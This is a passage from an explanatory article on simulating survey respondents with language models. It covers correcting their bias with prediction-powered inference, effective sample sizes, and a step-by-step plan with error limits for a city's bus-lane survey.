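| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.85 |
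| Each answer drawn separately from the real percentages | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Statistical model that also links pairs of questions | 1.09 | 0.98 |

GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini leave about the same amount uncovered, but for different reasons. GPT generates some strange synthetic people, while Gemini's stay close to common types and leave out unusual people. The statistical methods have an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same respondents they used for scoring.

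The researchers then adjusted the simulated answers until the percentages for each question matched the real ones. The models' coverage gaps fell to between 1.18 and 1.23, slightly better than drawing each answer separately but still worse than the statistical model, so correcting the percentages fixes only part of the problem. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found a similar result in Singapore by mapping which answers tend to go together. GPT-5.4's average answers were moderately accurate, but the links between its answers looked little like the real ones.

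A council can skip this check if it needs only the percentages for each question.

### Subtracting the error

Correction adjusts the percentages and is usually called prediction-powered inference. Survey statisticians have long used much the same arithmetic under the name "difference estimator". When the predictions come from a language model, sociologists also call the method a mixed subjects design, after *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025), which treats real people's answers as the standard and the model's answers as extra information that may or may not help.

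Suppose a council interviews 400 randomly chosen residents, and 48% support a bus lane. It gives the model each resident's demographics, and 60% of these synthetic counterparts support the lane. The simulation is 12 points too high for people whose real answers the council knows. The council then simulates 10,000 further residents who match the make-up of the city, and 62% of them support the lane. Assuming that the error is the same there:

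*corrected support = 62 − (60 − 48) = 50%*

The corrected figure is 50%, not the 48% found among the real people, because their 400 simulated counterparts were 2 points less supportive than the simulated city as a whole. This gap suggests that the random sample happened to include slightly too many of the kinds of people who oppose the lane. The size of the model's bias makes no difference. If the two simulated figures had been 80% and 82%, the corrected figure would still be 50%.

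How much of that 2-point adjustment to accept depends on how good the model is at telling supporters from opponents. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a version with a weight, which in this example becomes:

*corrected support = 48 + weight × (62 − 60)*

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight depends mainly on *r*, the correlation between real people's answers and those of their counterparts. If both sets of answers are equally spread out and the synthetic sample is very large, the best weight is *r* itself, and the survey becomes as precise as one with this many interviews:

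*effective sample = n ÷ (1 − r²)*

With the simple correction, under the same assumptions, the effective sample is n ÷ (2 × (1 − r)).

| Correlation | Corrected support, best weight | What 400 interviews are worth, best weight | What they are worth, simple correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48.4% | 417 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 49.0% | 533 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 49.6% | 1,111 | 1,000 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the average for Columbia's digital twins, the simple correction makes the estimate worse than the survey alone. It removes the bias but adds as much random error as dropping 150 interviews from the council's survey would. With the best weight, the model adds the equivalent of 17 interviews, and the margin of error falls from 4.9 points to 4.8. With a correlation of 0.8, it would fall to 2.9.

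Simulating more people can't make up for a low correlation, because the figures for the best weight already assume an unlimited number of synthetic residents. With 10,000 synthetic residents, the figure of 1,111 would fall to about 1,040.

### What correction has been worth so far

Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, one about opinions and one about health. They used Census Bureau records of more than three million real people instead of 10,000 invented residents, and predicted how each person would have answered.

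| Source of predictions | Gain in effective sample, opinions | Gain in effective sample, health |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Statistical models trained on the same survey | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Statistical models trained on earlier years | 7.5% | 12.2% |

A gain of 2.8% would be equivalent to adding about 11 interviews to a sample of 400, which would cost about $50 at the $4.50 per interview that Verasight paid. Gains were much larger for some questions, at 21% to 23% for marijuana legalisation and home ownership and around 35% for self-rated health. They were usually smaller for relationships between variables, such as how opinion changes with education when other characteristics stay the same.

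Other studies have found gains of a similar size. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues, in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), started with only 100 human answers and gained up to 14%. The much larger improvement from 13 Brazilian volunteers was in how well the results ranked proposals, and it came from models trained on real choices between those same proposals.

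Because the gains vary so much between questions, a council could also assign more interviews to some questions than to others. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past surveys, with both real and simulated answers, to predict which questions will be hard to correct, and gives those questions more of the interviews.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough real answers to measure the model's error reliably still need the model. Today, they usually don't if they are estimating a single percentage from 400 residents. The method makes more sense for a national health survey, where each interview is expensive and even a 10% gain saves hundreds of them.

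### Why last year's test may not count

Correcting simulated answers to a survey question requires real people's answers to the same question. Many users would like to avoid collecting these by testing a model on old questions and then trusting it on new ones. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it can't guarantee that the new answers are unbiased.

One reason is that the model may have seen the old results. A review they cite found that only one of 53 studies had compared models with people on new scenarios. Another reason is that accuracy varies from question to question, even within one survey. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) found that accuracy in Chile was above 90% on questions about trust in institutions but much lower on some others.

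High accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but its errors were related to the characteristic under study. Without correction, 95% confidence intervals based on those labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A simulation that is slightly too favourable about renters and slightly too harsh about owners would mislead a council comparing the two groups in the same way. Ludwig and colleagues, in *Large Language Models* (2024), conclude that researchers should always collect at least some real answers and use simulated ones to add to them, not replace them.

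Estimates for a group also need real answers from that group. If a fifth of the 400 residents rent, the council has answers from 80 renters, and a percentage based on them has a margin of error of about 11 points. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of 0.2, the corrected estimate is only as precise as a survey of about 83 renters. Correction can't produce a reliable figure for a small group from a handful of interviews, and it becomes unstable with very few people.

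The method relies on the survey being correct. If residents who distrust the council refuse to be interviewed, the corrected figure will leave out their views, just as the survey did. The synthetic population also has to match the city, because the subtraction works only if both sets of simulated people represent the same residents.

There is no agreed standard for how accurate simulated opinion must be. CIP has not announced a minimum accuracy, AAPOR leaves the choice to researchers, and Hullman and colleagues find little consensus on what would show that simulated people are valid. An error of 5 points may be harmless when a council is choosing which leaflet to test, but decisive when it is choosing whether to build. For now, each public body has to set its own limits and explain them.

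### A plan for a city survey

Suppose a city wants to know which version of a bus lane its residents would accept. Five routes, four sets of operating hours and three levels of parking charge make 60 versions, which is too many to ask everyone about. The council can afford to interview 1,000 randomly chosen residents, of whom 40% rent. It could proceed like this:

1. **Decide what the simulation is for.** The council will use it only to choose three versions for a shortlist. It publishes this purpose and its error limits before the first interview.
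2. **Fix the set-up.** The council records the model version, the prompts, the personas and how it will treat unusable replies, then changes nothing.
3. **Choose 20 of the 60 versions at random.** Each resident gives an opinion on eight of them, so about 400 people judge each version.
4. **Simulate the same residents.** The model receives their demographics but none of their answers.
5. **Build a simple rival.** A statistical model assumes that each route, timetable and charge adds or removes a fixed amount of support. It predicts each of the 20 versions from the real answers about the other 19.
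6. **Compare the results with the limits.**

Choosing the 20 versions at random partly solves the problem of old and new questions. Hullman and colleagues explain that a model's average error on a random selection from a fixed list is a fair estimate of its error on the whole list, even if some of the items were in its training data. The estimate applies only to these 60 versions. If the council picked the 20 itself, it might choose the most familiar ones, which the model would probably predict most accurately.

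| Check | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in support | 5 points | The council treats 45% to 55% as an even split, so a typical error shouldn't put the wrong side ahead in any clearer result |
| Largest error on one version | 12 points | One bad mistake could put an unpopular version on the shortlist |
| Average error among renters | 8 points | Only about 160 renters judge each version, so the survey is less precise |
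| Average error compared with the simple rival | Lower | Otherwise the council doesn't need the language model |
| Average change after reversing the answer options or rewording the personas | 3 points | A larger change could reorder the shortlist |
| Unusable replies | 2% | Discarding many replies could remove one kind of resident |

The limits have to allow for chance variation in the survey. With 400 answers per version, even a perfect simulation would appear wrong by about 2 points on average, and by about 3 among renters. A limit of 2 points would therefore reject good simulations. The council also rules out simulated figures for its 20 wards, because each ward would have only about 20 real answers per version. The margin of error would be 22 points, which is too wide to check the simulated figures.

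*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) also recommends abandoning a model whose bias is at least as large as the effect researchers want to detect. If the council needs to tell apart versions whose support differs by 6 points, a model that gets such differences wrong by 6 points or more can't usefully rank them.

Suppose the simulation's average error is 9 points, nearly always because it overstates support. It has failed, but the error looks steady enough to subtract. The council estimates the overstatement from ten of the surveyed versions and tests the corrected figures on the other ten, because testing on the same ten would make the correction look more accurate than it is. The average error falls to 4 points. If the simple rival method's error on the second ten is 3 points, the council uses that method and drops the language model.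 If it is 6 points, and the corrected simulation also meets the other limits, the council can use the simulation to help choose the shortlist.

The council should still expect some mistakes among the 40 versions that nobody was asked about. If the model were badly wrong on six of the 60, a random choice of 20 would miss all six about 8% of the time. The model's pass also expires when the supplier changes the model or after six months, whichever comes first, since residents may change their minds. Before choosing a route, the council interviews a new random sample about the three shortlisted versions and publishes their answers.
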